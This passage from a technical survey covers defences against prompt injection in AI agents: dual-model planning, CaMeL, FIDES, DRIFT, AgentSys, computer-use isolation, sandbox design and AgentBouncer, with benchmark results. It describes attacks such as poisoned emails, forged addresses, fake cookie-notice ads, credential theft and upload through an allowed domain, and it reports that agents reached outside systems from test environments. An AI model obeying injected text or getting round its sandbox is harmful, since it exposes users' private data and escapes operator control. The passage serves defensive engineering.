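The planner doesn't see the summary because an injected instruction can survive summarising. Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model must choose from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that the output is one of them and then pass it to the planner.

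Willison also called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner undoes the protection. The user also still reads what the quarantined model writes. A malicious email could put instructions in the summary for the user to paste private data into an attacker's website, or could hide the data in the address of a link or image. He would therefore let the assistant show only links and images from approved addresses.

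### CaMeL: the plan as a program

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced CaMeL, identifies a more basic gap in the pattern. Willison (2025) recounts its example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the agent to send Bob a document he requested at their last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. The planner correctly leaves the notes to the quarantined model. But if an attacker has planted instructions in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the planner, which receives only a variable name, will send the document there.

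This example shows the difference between two properties described by Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), who later adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer screen. *Control-flow integrity* means that the planner alone determines which calls run, in what order and under what conditions. *Data-flow security* means that untrusted data cannot manipulate the arguments of those calls or the values that decide the conditions. The dual-model pattern provides only control-flow integrity, and CaMeL adds a mechanism for data-flow security.

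CaMeL works as follows:

1. The planner receives the user's request and writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python. No tool has run at this point.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, executes the program one step at a time.
3. When the program needs a value from free text, it calls the quarantined model and specifies the type of the answer, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to each value. They record where the value came from and who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their history.
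5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a Python function that checks the tags on the arguments. The call then goes ahead, stops, or waits for the user's approval.

Like CaMeL, ACE runs a program that a model wrote in advance. ACE checks the flow of data before execution, whereas CaMeL checks each call just before it happens.

For John's report, a simplified program might look like this:

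```
messages = search_email("John")
address = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Find John's email address", messages, type=EmailAddress)
report = search_drive("annual report")
send_email(to=address, subject="Annual report", attachment=report)
```

The search returns several of John's messages and the stranger's email, which contains the instruction to forward the tax documents. The quarantined model reads that instruction, which may affect its output, but the model has no access to the drive and its output can only fill the variable `address`. No line of the program fetches the tax documents, so this attack fails whatever the email contains.

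A more careful attacker would supply a forged address for John, which would pass the type check here as it would in ACE. The outcome then depends on the policy. A policy that requires a trusted recipient would stop the call and ask the user, because `address` comes from a set of messages that includes one from a stranger. A policy that limits who can read the data would also stop the attack if the report's tags allowed only the user's colleagues to read it.

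However, the policy can't distinguish a correct address from a forged one. John's real address, extracted from the same search, would have the same history as the forged one, so CaMeL would also hold up an email to John unless his address was on a list the user trusted. The user then has to notice a wrong address in a dialog that usually contains the right one. IsolateGPT's permission dialogs have the same weakness. Willison is also uneasy about relying on users to think about security policies, which he finds difficult even after two decades of involvement in application security.

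Other false values can get through without any dialog. Suppose the user asks the agent to send John a summary of the week's emails, John's address is already in the contacts, and the policy checks only the recipient. A prompt injection in one of the emails can make the quarantined model write a misleading summary, which the agent then sends to John through a permitted call. A policy could require the text to be trusted too, but then the agent could never send anyone a summary of untrusted emails.

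The separation has a privacy benefit. The planner needs only the user's request, so a powerful hosted model can write the program while a smaller model on the user's own machine reads the private data.

### FIDES: labels in the usual loop

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes both CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES as implementations of the dual-model pattern, but they plan differently. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), keeps the usual agent loop and controls what enters the planner's context. It relies on labels that the system updates as the agent runs.

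Each piece of data has a label with two parts. The integrity part is T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and the confidentiality part is L (public) or H (secret). Data may flow from trusted to untrusted and from public to secret, but not the other way, so T ⊑ U and L ⊑ H. When the agent combines data, the result takes the least trusted and most secret label of its inputs:

(i₁, c₁) ⊔ (i₂, c₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, c₁ ⊔ c₂), where T ⊔ U = U and L ⊔ H = H

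For example, text based on both a public web page labelled (U, L) and a company database record labelled (T, H) is labelled (U, H).

Most offices need finer distinctions than public and secret, so the confidentiality part can instead list the people who may read the data. When data is combined, only people who may read every input may read the result. For example, if Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read text that draws on both.

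Ordinary code checks the labels before each tool call. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies:

- A consequential call, such as a bank transfer, may run only if the call and its arguments are trusted.
- A call that sends data may run only if every recipient is a permitted reader of that data.

The policy on recipients limits the damage from an injection, though it does not prevent one by itself. An attacker could still influence the call, but the agent can send data only to people who are allowed to have it.

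In an ordinary loop, these policies would soon stop the agent from working. Anything in the context might influence the model's output, so the output has to take the combined label of the entire context. After the agent reads one email from a stranger, the context is untrusted and the policies block every later consequential call.

FIDES avoids this by hiding data selectively. When a tool returns a result, ordinary code compares the label of each field with the label of the context. If a field would make the context less trusted or more secret, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner sees the remaining fields. In an inbox listing, for example, it might see when each message arrived but not the subject or body.

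The planner can still pass a hidden variable to a tool, so a call and its arguments can have different labels. A policy for sending messages can require the decision to send and the choice of recipient to be trusted while allowing the text to be untrusted. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that this still allows a misleading summary, as CaMeL does.

When the planner needs to know what a variable contains, it can inspect the variable, but this adds both the content and its label to the context, and the policies may then block later calls. It can instead ask a quarantined model about the variable and specify the type of the answer. FIDES adds this type to the label and ranks types by how much information they can carry, from a yes/no answer through a choice from a list to free text. A policy may then accept a yes/no answer from an untrusted source because one bit is too little to carry an injected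 instruction.

Costa and colleagues illustrate this with a request to check the three latest emails for a meeting invitation and create a calendar event if there is one. The planner fetches the emails into a variable, has the quarantined model check them for an invitation, and reads only the yes-or-no answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it. An attacker could still cause a false appointment, but the planner never reads anything that could make it send a file instead.

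The formal guarantee is *explicit secrecy*, which means that secret data does not flow directly to a place where the policy forbids it. An observer might still infer something about the data from which tools the agent calls, or from timing. Costa and colleagues chose not to enforce non-interference, a stronger property, because it would in effect forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had used a tool that might read a secret.

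### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using one of the benchmark's strongest fixed attacks. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary loop, not counting cases that AgentDojo misjudged. With the policy checks on, none succeeded against either FIDES or the ordinary loop.

Without policy checks, 21 injections succeeded against FIDES, about as many as the 20 that succeeded against an add-on that removes irrelevant tools before the agent starts. Hiding data is therefore not enough to protect FIDES, because the planner may choose to inspect a variable, and only the policy can then stop the resulting call. Hiding data does let the agent complete more tasks under the policies, as the utility figures without attacks show.

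| Setting | Ordinary loop | Ordinary loop with policies | FIDES without policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 63.8% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner with the same policies. But it completes far fewer than an unprotected agent, with the mean across the four settings falling from 84.3% to 50.0%.

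Some of the loss came from GPT-4o, which confused variable names and did not always use the quarantined model when it should have. With o1, a reasoning model, FIDES's score in the travel setting rose from 41% to 68%, and its average lead over the ordinary loop with policies grew to 16%. Other losses are intentional. Many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, and the policies are meant to stop an untrusted file from causing a payment.

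The result of zero successful attacks also depends partly on how the data was labelled. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company deploying FIDES has no such list, and an attack through a field that someone had wrongly labelled as trusted would pass the checks. The count also excludes attacks that change only text, as well as actions that the policies permit. The tested version left out the restriction on answer types, so these results do not show how well restricting answers to yes or no keeps attacks out.

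Willison quotes the DeepMind researchers' claim that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result for utility from a later test, which ran CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini for comparison with the paper's own system. No attack succeeded. However, CaMeL completed only 30.0% of tasks when it was not under attack, compared with 63.5% for the unprotected agent. The 30.0% figure probably understates what CaMeL can do with a stronger planner, because GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model and CaMeL's planner must write a working program for data it cannot see.

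### Why some tasks defeat a fixed plan

A better planner cannot solve the whole problem, because some tasks do not have a plan that anyone could write in advance. Costa and colleagues define this precisely. Let ⟦t⟧(d) be the set of action sequences that complete task t when the stored data is d, leaving out queries to models, and let D be the set of all states the data might be in. A task is *data independent* if at least one sequence works in every state:

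⋂ ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

"Send my three latest emails to John" meets this condition because the same two calls work whatever the emails contain. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" does not meet it, because the list might include booking a room or paying an invoice, and no single sequence of calls would work for both. Costa and colleagues call tasks like the second one data dependent, and these correspond closely to context-dependent tasks.

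CaMeL's programs can handle some of these tasks, such as creating a calendar event only if an email contains an invitation. Like ACE, though, CaMeL can follow only the branches that its planner included in advance. It therefore cannot follow installation steps in a README, because the steps exist only in untrusted text that the planner cannot read. If the planner could read the file and followed every instruction in it, it would also carry out any steps an attacker had added. FIDES lets its planner inspect the README, but its policy then blocks the consequential calls that the installation needs.

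How much this matters in a benchmark depends on its mix of tasks. Costa and colleagues classified 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks as data dependent, along with 10% of its travel tasks, 43.8% of its banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks. That is about a fifth of all 97 tasks, so an overall AgentDojo score mostly reflects tasks that suit a fixed plan. The scoring is also lenient, because a planner that could not read untrusted data still got credit for some data-dependent tasks, partly by guessing and partly because the correct outcome was to do nothing.

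### Letting the plan change

DRIFT starts with a plan but lets the agent depart from it. *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that static policies either miss attacks or restrict the agent too much, because many decisions depend on what the agent finds while working.

Before any tool runs, a planner lists the shortest sequence of tool calls that should complete the request. For each call, it also writes a checklist of the parameters it needs and where their values should come from. The checklist is meant to catch attacks that use the planned tool with different arguments. If the user wants a flight from Paris to London, an injected instruction to book one from London to New York would match the planned sequence but not the checklist.

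The agent then works in a normal loop while a validator compares each proposed call with the plan. If the call was not planned, the validator's response depends on what the tool does:

- **Read:** The call only retrieves data, so the validator allows it.
- **Write or execute:** The call changes data or affects a third party, for example by sending an email. A model judges whether it fits the user's original request. If it does, DRIFT adds the call to the plan, and if it does not, DRIFT asks the user.

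A separate model, the injection isolator, checks each tool result for instructions that conflict with the user's request, and ordinary code masks any it finds before the result enters the agent's context. The validator could not catch an instruction to recommend a particular hotel in the final answer, because following it requires no tool call.

These rules let the agent follow a README to some extent. It can open any other files it needs, and it can run an installation command if the validator's model classifies the command as part of the user's request. But this means the agent reads untrusted text again, and its protection depends partly on models' judgements. The rule for reading also seems permissive. Opening the tax documents does not change them, but it puts them into the context of an agent that is about to send an email.

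With GPT-4o-mini, DRIFT reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 30.7% to 1.4%. Its utility exceeded CaMeL's by 18.9 percentage points without an attack and by 15.5 points under attack. The tests treated every request for the user's approval as denied. Utility might therefore be higher with a real user, but security would depend on what that user approved.

AgentSys instead gives each tool result a separate, temporary memory. Wen and colleagues designed it after finding that early injections are especially dangerous in an ordinary agent, because they stay in the context for the rest of the task. In AgentDojo tasks that took four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the injection was in the first result, 15.4% when it was in the second and 5.9% when it was in the third.

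In AgentSys, the main agent declares which fields it needs from a tool's output before seeing any of it. To find John's email address in an inbox, it might list a name and an email address, both as text. A worker agent then receives the raw search result, the list of fields and a record of the tool calls so far, but not the user's request or the conversation. The worker extracts the fields, ordinary code passes them to the main agent, and AgentSys discards everything else in the worker's memory.

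A worker may call other tools if it needs more information, and each of those results goes to a new worker. This lets the agent take steps that nobody planned, but a misled worker could also attempt a harmful call. Suppose the worker follows the stranger's email and tries to forward the tax documents. Trying to send an email triggers a validator, a model that receives the user's request, the record of calls and the proposed call, but none of the raw tool results. Forwarding tax documents to an outside address does not fit the request to email John a report, so the validator should reject the call. Another model then removes text that resembles instructions from the search result, and the worker starts again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

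The main agent in AgentSys is less isolated than CaMeL's planner because it reads the values that workers return, and a text field can contain an injected instruction. By Wen and colleagues' own description, the code that admits these values checks only that they form a valid JSON object, not that they match the declared fields, even though they call the values "schema-validated". AgentSys also doesn't record where a value came from. If the worker returned a forged address for John, the main agent could send the report there without any warning, because the validator checks only calls that workers make.

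On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate was 0.78%, and utility without an attack was 64.4%, slightly above the unprotected agent's 63.5%. Wen and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. With separate memories but no validator or text removal, the attack success rate was 2.19% and utility was 56.1%. With the validator and text removal but no separate memories, the attack success rate rose to 8.62%. Most of the security therefore came from the isolation, whereas in Tool-Guard it came from the checks.

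### Planning before seeing the screen

Foerster and colleagues got CaMeL to work with computer-use agents, which operate through screenshots, clicks and typing. Their planner writes a single program with branches for the situations the agent is likely to meet. Such agents seem a poor fit for a planner that is not allowed to see the screenshots, because they ordinarily take a new one after each action and then decide what to do next.

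The planner follows a method called NOVA, which organises the program into repeated steps of observing, verifying and acting. A quarantined vision model describes the screen. A quarantined language model then checks the description against a condition the planner wrote in advance, such as whether a cookie notice is visible. The interpreter uses the answer to choose a branch, and the program clicks or types only after this check. The planner receives no information about which branch the program took.

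Such programs are long because they have to cover many possible situations. They averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, while CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo averaged 52 lines, 5 tool calls and 4 branches. About half of a program was alternatives that did not run. The planner's instructions also made a large difference. Given three attempts at each of 60 tasks, the agent solved 35 with NOVA and 11 with a generic prompt.

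Foerster and colleagues report that isolation retained up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop applications. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without isolation and limited to 15 steps, solved 109 of the 339 tasks that OSWorld can check automatically. The isolated agent solved 62 of those 109, or 57%, but it had five attempts at each task. On its first attempt, it solved 31, or 28.4%.

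The reported 19% improvement for UI-TARS, a small open model, needs a similar correction because it compares three attempts with one. Without isolation, the model solved 60 of the 339 tasks in one attempt. With isolation, it solved 51 on the first attempt and 77 within three. Extra attempts are also less useful outside a benchmark, where someone has to work out which attempt succeeded and a failed one may already have changed the user's files.

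Better planners should raise these numbers. Foerster and colleagues tried three different models for reading the screen, and the results after five attempts differed by at most 3.3 percentage points. Changing the planner had a much larger effect. On a set of 17 tasks, the agent solved 12 with GPT-5 as its planner and 4 with the weakest of the nine planners tested.

#### Steering the agent between planned branches

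The attacker cannot add an action to the program, but can still influence which of the planned actions the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. They left out CaMeL's usual policies, which offer little help here because the same click could log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

The simplest attack uses cookie notices, which are so common that the planner routinely includes a step to look for one and click to accept it. An attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. The vision model then returns the advertisement's position, and the agent clicks on it and lands on the attacker's website. In another attack, optimised pixels in a banner made the vision model choose a link to a particular drug instead of the one the task called for, and give a plausible reason for its choice.

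An attacker who wants visitors for a website needs only one false answer, but more serious attacks also depend on what the user's task involves. To redirect a payment, the attacker needs a program that already makes one and must falsify at least two answers consistently, such as the positions of the recipient field and the confirm button. To steal data, the attacker needs a program that both reads and sends information.

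Foerster and colleagues tried two defences. In the first, a separate model compares the vision model's answer with the page's underlying structure. The second adds a model that checks the screenshot. The first flagged 6 of 10 fake cookie notices in standard Google advertisements, and the second flagged 5 of 10 in HTML5 advertisements, which give the attacker more control over the page's structure. The pixel attack evaded both defences. On 17 harmless tasks, the first raised false alarms on 4 and the second on 3.

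#### What the isolation costs

The researchers also measured token use and cost on 17 OSWorld tasks, with up to five attempts per task for the defended agents.

| Set-up | Tokens relative to no defence | Cost for the 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.0× | Not priced |
| CaMeL | 1.9× | $5.40 |
| CaMeL with structural check | 5.0× | $11.57 |
| CaMeL with structural and screenshot checks | 6.6× | $18.37 |
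| FIDES | 29.6× | $76.07 |

The costs cover the hosted models that plan and check. They exclude UI-TARS, which read the screen and ran on the researchers' own hardware, so the undefended agent was not free. The checks cost more than the isolation because they use expensive models and process long descriptions of the page.

FIDES costs 14 times as much as CaMeL because it sends the entire history to the planner at each step, whereas CaMeL calls the planner once per attempt. Foerster and colleagues also had to loosen FIDES so that its planner could see yes/no answers about the screen. With unlimited answers, the planner could gradually reconstruct hidden text, so they capped the number of calls at 70 and the planner's reuse of any variable at 5. Of the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had solved by itself, FIDES solved 40 within five attempts and CaMeL solved 39, so the higher cost brought almost no additional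 utility.

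## Confining the code that tools run

CaMeL and FIDES control which tool calls an agent makes, but neither can monitor what happens after a call starts a program. For example, if the agent downloads a script to convert John's report from a spreadsheet to a PDF, the plan contains only one harmless-looking step.

A sandbox limits what that script can do. To open a file or contact a server, a program makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles these requests and how many kinds of request reach the host.

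### Four kinds of sandbox

The lightest kind is a restricted process, an ordinary program that runs directly on the host with some of its rights removed. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) builds one for agents from two Linux features. Landlock limits the files and network ports a process can use, and seccomp, which IsolateGPT also uses, blocks selected system calls. A supervisor outside the sandbox handles decisions that depend on the details of a request, such as which server the code is trying to contact. Sandlock needs no administrator rights. On the researchers' workstation, it added about 5 ms to start-up, and the Redis database ran as fast inside the sandbox as outside.

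Code in a restricted process still uses the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could expose the whole machine. A flaw in the supervisor could expose the user's account. Wang and Zheng assume that the kernel and the supervisor are both sound.

A container also gives the code its own view of the file system, processes and network, but it shares the host's kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products that run agents' code. Inside Daytona, which uses ordinary containers, the kernel version was the same as the host's. Any known kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger therefore applies inside the container until someone patches the host. Docker, a common container system, takes about 300 ms to start, according to Wang and Zheng. They also found that Redis's slowest responses took longer in Docker than in Sandlock.

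A user-space kernel such as gVisor is a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program on the host. gVisor's main component, the Sentry, handles the code's system calls itself and makes a smaller range of calls to the host's kernel. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests, a filter limited the Sentry to 84 kinds of system call. An attacker who exploited a flaw in the Sentry would control a process on the host, but the filter would still limit which system calls that process could make.

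This extra layer slows some operations. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 ms to each new network connection and 20% to 40% to sequential file reads. These delays are small beside the 500 to 3,000 ms that the model took to respond, although software builds that read many files may slow down more. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026), published on gVisor's own website, reports that Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents. It compares gVisor with ordinary containers in more than 74,000 side-by-side runs and reports that targeted fixes essentially closed the gap.

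A small virtual machine, or microVM, gives the code its own kernel on virtual hardware. An attacker who exploits a flaw in that kernel must still break through the program that runs the virtual machine, such as Firecracker, to reach the host. A filter limits Firecracker to 55 kinds of system call. Wang and Zheng list a start-up time of about 100 ms for Firecracker, but a hosted service can take longer. Rivet's *Benchmarks* page lists a median of 440 ms and a 95th percentile of 950 ms for E2B, a service that uses Firecracker. Rivet makes a competing product, so its figures need independent confirmation.

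The table combines Wang and Zheng's approximate start-up times with Andronchik and Lokhmakov's count of the different system calls that reached the host during a small data-analysis job.

| Sandbox | Kernel that handles the code's system calls | Start-up time | Kinds of system call reaching the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process (Sandlock) | The host's | 6 ms | Not tested |
| Container (Docker; Daytona for the count) | The host's | 300 ms | 62 |
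| User-space kernel (gVisor) | A separate kernel running as a program | 200 ms | 41 |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | A separate kernel in a virtual machine | 100 ms | 13 |

The type of sandbox does not determine how safe a product is. Andronchik and Lokhmakov also checked whether code could reach 14 kernel features that past attacks had exploited. It reached 5 in gVisor, 7 in E2B, 11 in Daytona and 12 in Arrakis, another microVM product. These counts are hard to compare, because a feature reached in a container belongs to the host's kernel, while one reached in a microVM usually belongs to the virtual machine's. Code that reaches a feature may also be unable to exploit it, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov do not rank the products overall.

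They conclude that the most important difference between products for operators is how each one picks up new versions of its sandbox software. The delay ranged from none to more than 471 days. E2B's self-hosted edition had not changed its default version of Firecracker for 399 days. Buyers therefore have reason to check the sandbox's version as well as its type.

Start-up time matters most when every command gets a new sandbox. Wang and Zheng note that an agent may run dozens of commands a minute, and at 30 commands, a 300 ms start-up would take nine seconds of each minute. Reusing one sandbox for the whole task avoids most of this delay. *Readie* (2026) instead speeds up container-level sandboxes with start-up snapshots that also work for code the system has not run before. In tests on 15,000 scripts, the snapshots reduced start-up time and total running time.

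### Setting the limits

Any of these sandboxes can still give the code too much access. Setting one up takes five steps, and dangerous mistakes usually produce no error message.

#### Limit writable files

The code should be able to write only to the folder it needs for the task. If it can write elsewhere, it can change a file that another program will later run outside the sandbox, such as a script that runs whenever the user opens a terminal.

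The task's folder may contain such files too. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex keeps the folders that hold its settings and the project's version history read-only, even when the rest of the project is writable. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three flaws in its coding agent, Claude Code, that let a project's files take effect before the user agreed to trust the folder. In the simplest case, opening a project could run a command from its settings file.

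A limit that is too strict makes commands fail with permission errors, but one that is too loose is easy to miss because everything appears to work. The developer should therefore test the limit by trying to write outside the folder, both directly and through a symbolic link (a file that points to another location). Codex has a command for running a program in its sandbox, which makes this test easy.

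#### Deny network access except to listed addresses

Network limits keep code from sending out data it can read, such as the user's SSH keys (files that grant access to other machines). Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that these limits work only in combination with file limits, because code with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

In a test at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, the model had little basis for treating them as an attack. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the theft.

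An overly broad network rule can go unnoticed, whereas a missing address soon causes a failed download. In Codex, for example, turning on network access without the network proxy allows connections to any address. In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that agents had reached outside systems from misconfigured test environments. Developers should therefore confirm that a connection to an unlisted address fails before they give the agent real work.

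A correct list of allowed domains can still permit too much. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, needs to contact Anthropic's servers, so its list included them. A malicious file in a user's folder got Claude to upload other files to the attacker's account on those servers. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination. Anthropic fixed the flaw with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. It now advises treating each listed domain as permission to use every function available there.

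After a permitted domain name passes the check, an attacker may also point it to a different machine. OpenAI says that Codex's protection reduces this risk but does not remove it. Sandlock looks up each name once, at the start, and keeps the address it finds.

#### Keep credentials outside, behind a proxy

A script cannot steal a password or token that it cannot reach. When Claude Code runs in the cloud, its sandbox contains only a limited credential for a proxy. The proxy checks each Git operation, including which branch it would change, and adds the real token before sending it to GitHub. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it installs software and removes them before the agent starts.

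A real token left inside the sandbox is easy to miss because the agent still works normally. A developer can look for one by listing the environment variables and searching the configuration files from inside the sandbox. The proxy also needs careful rules, because code that cannot read a token can still misuse any operation the proxy permits.

#### Reset state between tasks

A script can leave behind a file that affects the next task, or private data that another user's task can read. Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, therefore gives each session a temporary file system. Sandlock can hold back a program's file changes until someone accepts or discards them.

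A developer can test the reset by creating a marker file in one task and looking for it in the next. A task that works only on a used machine is also a warning sign, because it may depend on what earlier tasks left behind. Resetting the sandbox is not enough if the agent also keeps notes or memory elsewhere, since injected text saved there will return in the next session.

#### Log refusals

A refused request may mean that the limits are too strict or that something tried to break them. OpenAI (2026), in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, describes using its logs both to see how often the network limits block or interrupt work and to help the security team work out why the agent attempted something unusual.

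An empty log may mean that nothing went wrong or that logging does not work, so a developer should trigger a refusal and check that the log records it. Codex does not export logs by default, and its command-line version cannot send them to an outside collector while network access is off. Logs should also include permitted actions, because the upload from Claude Cowork was an authorised request and would not have appeared in a list of refusals.

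Strong isolation can make monitoring harder. Companies that tried Claude Cowork found that their security software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### The wrong file from inside a perfect sandbox

Suppose all five settings are correct and the conversion script runs in a microVM. The script turns the spreadsheet into a PDF and saves it beside the user's tax documents. The agent then emails the tax documents to John by mistake.

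No sandbox rule prevents this error. The user allowed the agent to read the folder and send email, the mail server is on the list, and the proxy adds a valid credential. The sandbox has no information about which file the user meant. Catching the error requires either a check on the email itself, such as the user's approval, or a rule about who may receive the tax documents. Information-flow control can enforce such a rule.

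### The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex run on developers' own machines, where they need access to real projects. Both run commands in restricted processes, using macOS's built-in Seatbelt sandbox or, on Linux, a tool called bubblewrap. The restrictions also apply to any program that a command starts.

Claude Code at first asked for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. By Anthropic's count, users approved about 93% of these prompts. The sandbox now lets Claude Code read files, write within the project and run commands there without asking, while network access stays off by default. Anthropic reports that this reduced permission prompts by 84%, a figure it first gave for its internal usage. The figure measures convenience rather than how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

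OpenAI's *Sandbox* page describes three modes for Codex. In read-only mode, Codex needs approval to edit files or run commands. In workspace-write mode, the usual choice for local work, it can edit the project and run routine commands. Full-access mode removes the sandbox. A separate approval policy determines whether Codex asks before it crosses the sandbox's limits, and a second model can review some of these requests in place of the user.

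That arrangement leaves a way out of the sandbox. Anthropic points out that in Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to confine each command, so a persuasive injection or a careless approval can let a command run without the sandbox's restrictions. Organisations can partly prevent this. OpenAI's settings for its own staff, for example, do not allow full-access mode.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a related weakness in tests of Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Some access checks covered only one tool, so an agent could use the shell to make a change that its file tool had refused. A sandbox around the whole process would apply to both tools, but it would not separate the user's instructions from untrusted text inside the agent. The researchers tested whether such boundaries held and did not measure how often attacks would succeed.

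Claude Cowork uses a full virtual machine because its users are less likely to be able to judge a shell command. The first version also ran the agent's loop inside the machine, so the product stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop out of the machine but still runs the code there. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some need to communicate with other programs on the computer. Companies must therefore decide which of those servers to trust, as they would with any other software.

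### Anthropic's managed agents

Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents also separates the loop from the code. The company's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the first version kept everything in one container, so the session was lost if the container failed. Model-written code also ran in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection only had to get the model to read them.

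The current version has three parts:

- **Session:** a log of everything that has happened, stored outside the other two parts.
- **Harness:** the program that runs the agent's loop, calls the model and passes on its tool calls.
- **Sandbox:** the environment where the model's code runs and edits files.

The harness calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending it a name and an input and receiving text. If a sandbox fails, the harness reports an error to the model, which can request a new sandbox. If the harness fails, a replacement reads the log and continues from the last event. Access tokens for outside tools stay in a vault, and a proxy uses them on the agent's behalf.

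For Git, the service instead uses an access token to clone the repository, then adds the token to the local Git configuration so that the agent can push changes without handling the token itself. In an ordinary Git setup, however, code in the sandbox could read a token stored that way. Anyone copying the design should check for this, or put Git behind a proxy as Claude Code's cloud version does.

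Anthropic reports that the median wait for the model's first output fell by about 60%, and the 95th percentile by more than 90%. Sessions used to wait for a container even if they never ran code, but now the harness starts one only when the model needs it. These are the company's figures for its own service, but they show that separation can save time when it removes work from the start of a session.

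Jing and colleagues describe managed agents and CaMeL as part of a general move towards enforced boundaries. Unlike CaMeL's planner, the model in a managed agent reads whatever text the sandbox returns. Separating the sandbox from the credentials and the agent loop keeps a malicious script away from both, but the script's output can still contain an injection.

### AgentBouncer: judging each system call

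Fixed limits are hard to choose for a coding agent because each task needs different files and addresses. The add-on defence in *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) therefore combines fixed rules with a model that judges individual system calls while a tool is running.

AgentBouncer intercepts system calls that involve files, programs, processes or the network before the kernel carries them out. It makes each decision in this order:

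1. If the model has already judged the same request during this task, AgentBouncer reuses that decision.
2. If not, it checks 60 fixed rules, which allow common actions such as running the system's own programs.
3. If no rule applies, it checks whether the model has already approved the whole folder or group of web addresses.
4. Otherwise, the model judges whether the request is safe and whether the task needs it.

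The model receives the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason for it, but not the output of earlier tools. An unsafe request fails with a permission error, but the rest of the program can continue. A network proxy gives the model the full address and content of web requests, because a system call alone would provide only a numerical address and port.

Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer with 340 attacks on an agent that was fixing real software issues from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of coding tasks. The attacks came through injected instructions, malicious tools, planted scripts or a poisoned repository. The table compares AgentBouncer with three other defences. AgentSpec checks the text of each tool call against fixed rules. AgentSentinel monitors what a tool does and uses a model to decide whether to stop it. Joos and Pradel adapted the third, DRIFT, for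 an agent with unrestricted shell access.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved without an attack | Harmless tool calls that the defence made fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% | n/a |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% | 0.25% |
| AgentSpec | 28.8% | 63.5% | 25.9% |
| AgentSentinel | 33.8% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| DRIFT | 83.5% | 67.1% | 1.0% |

With only 85 tasks in the test without attacks, differences of a few percentage points in the middle column mean little.

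AgentSpec stopped many attacks with an overly broad rule that refused every command that used Python. This blocked planted scripts but also kept the agent from testing its own work. AgentSpec missed 89.4% of attacks through malicious tools, because a call to such a tool looks harmless. Its rules were written for the collection of attacks that Joos and Pradel adapted, so it might do worse against others.

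AgentSentinel monitors what a tool does, but it reacts only afterwards. In 24 cases, the attack had fully succeeded by the time AgentSentinel stopped the program. It also missed most attacks that shut down other programs, because it did not monitor that kind of event.

Protecting an agent's plan does not replace confining the code its tools run. DRIFT, which protects the plan, stopped about two thirds of the attacks that used injected instructions but none of the others, because it could not monitor what a tool or script did once running.

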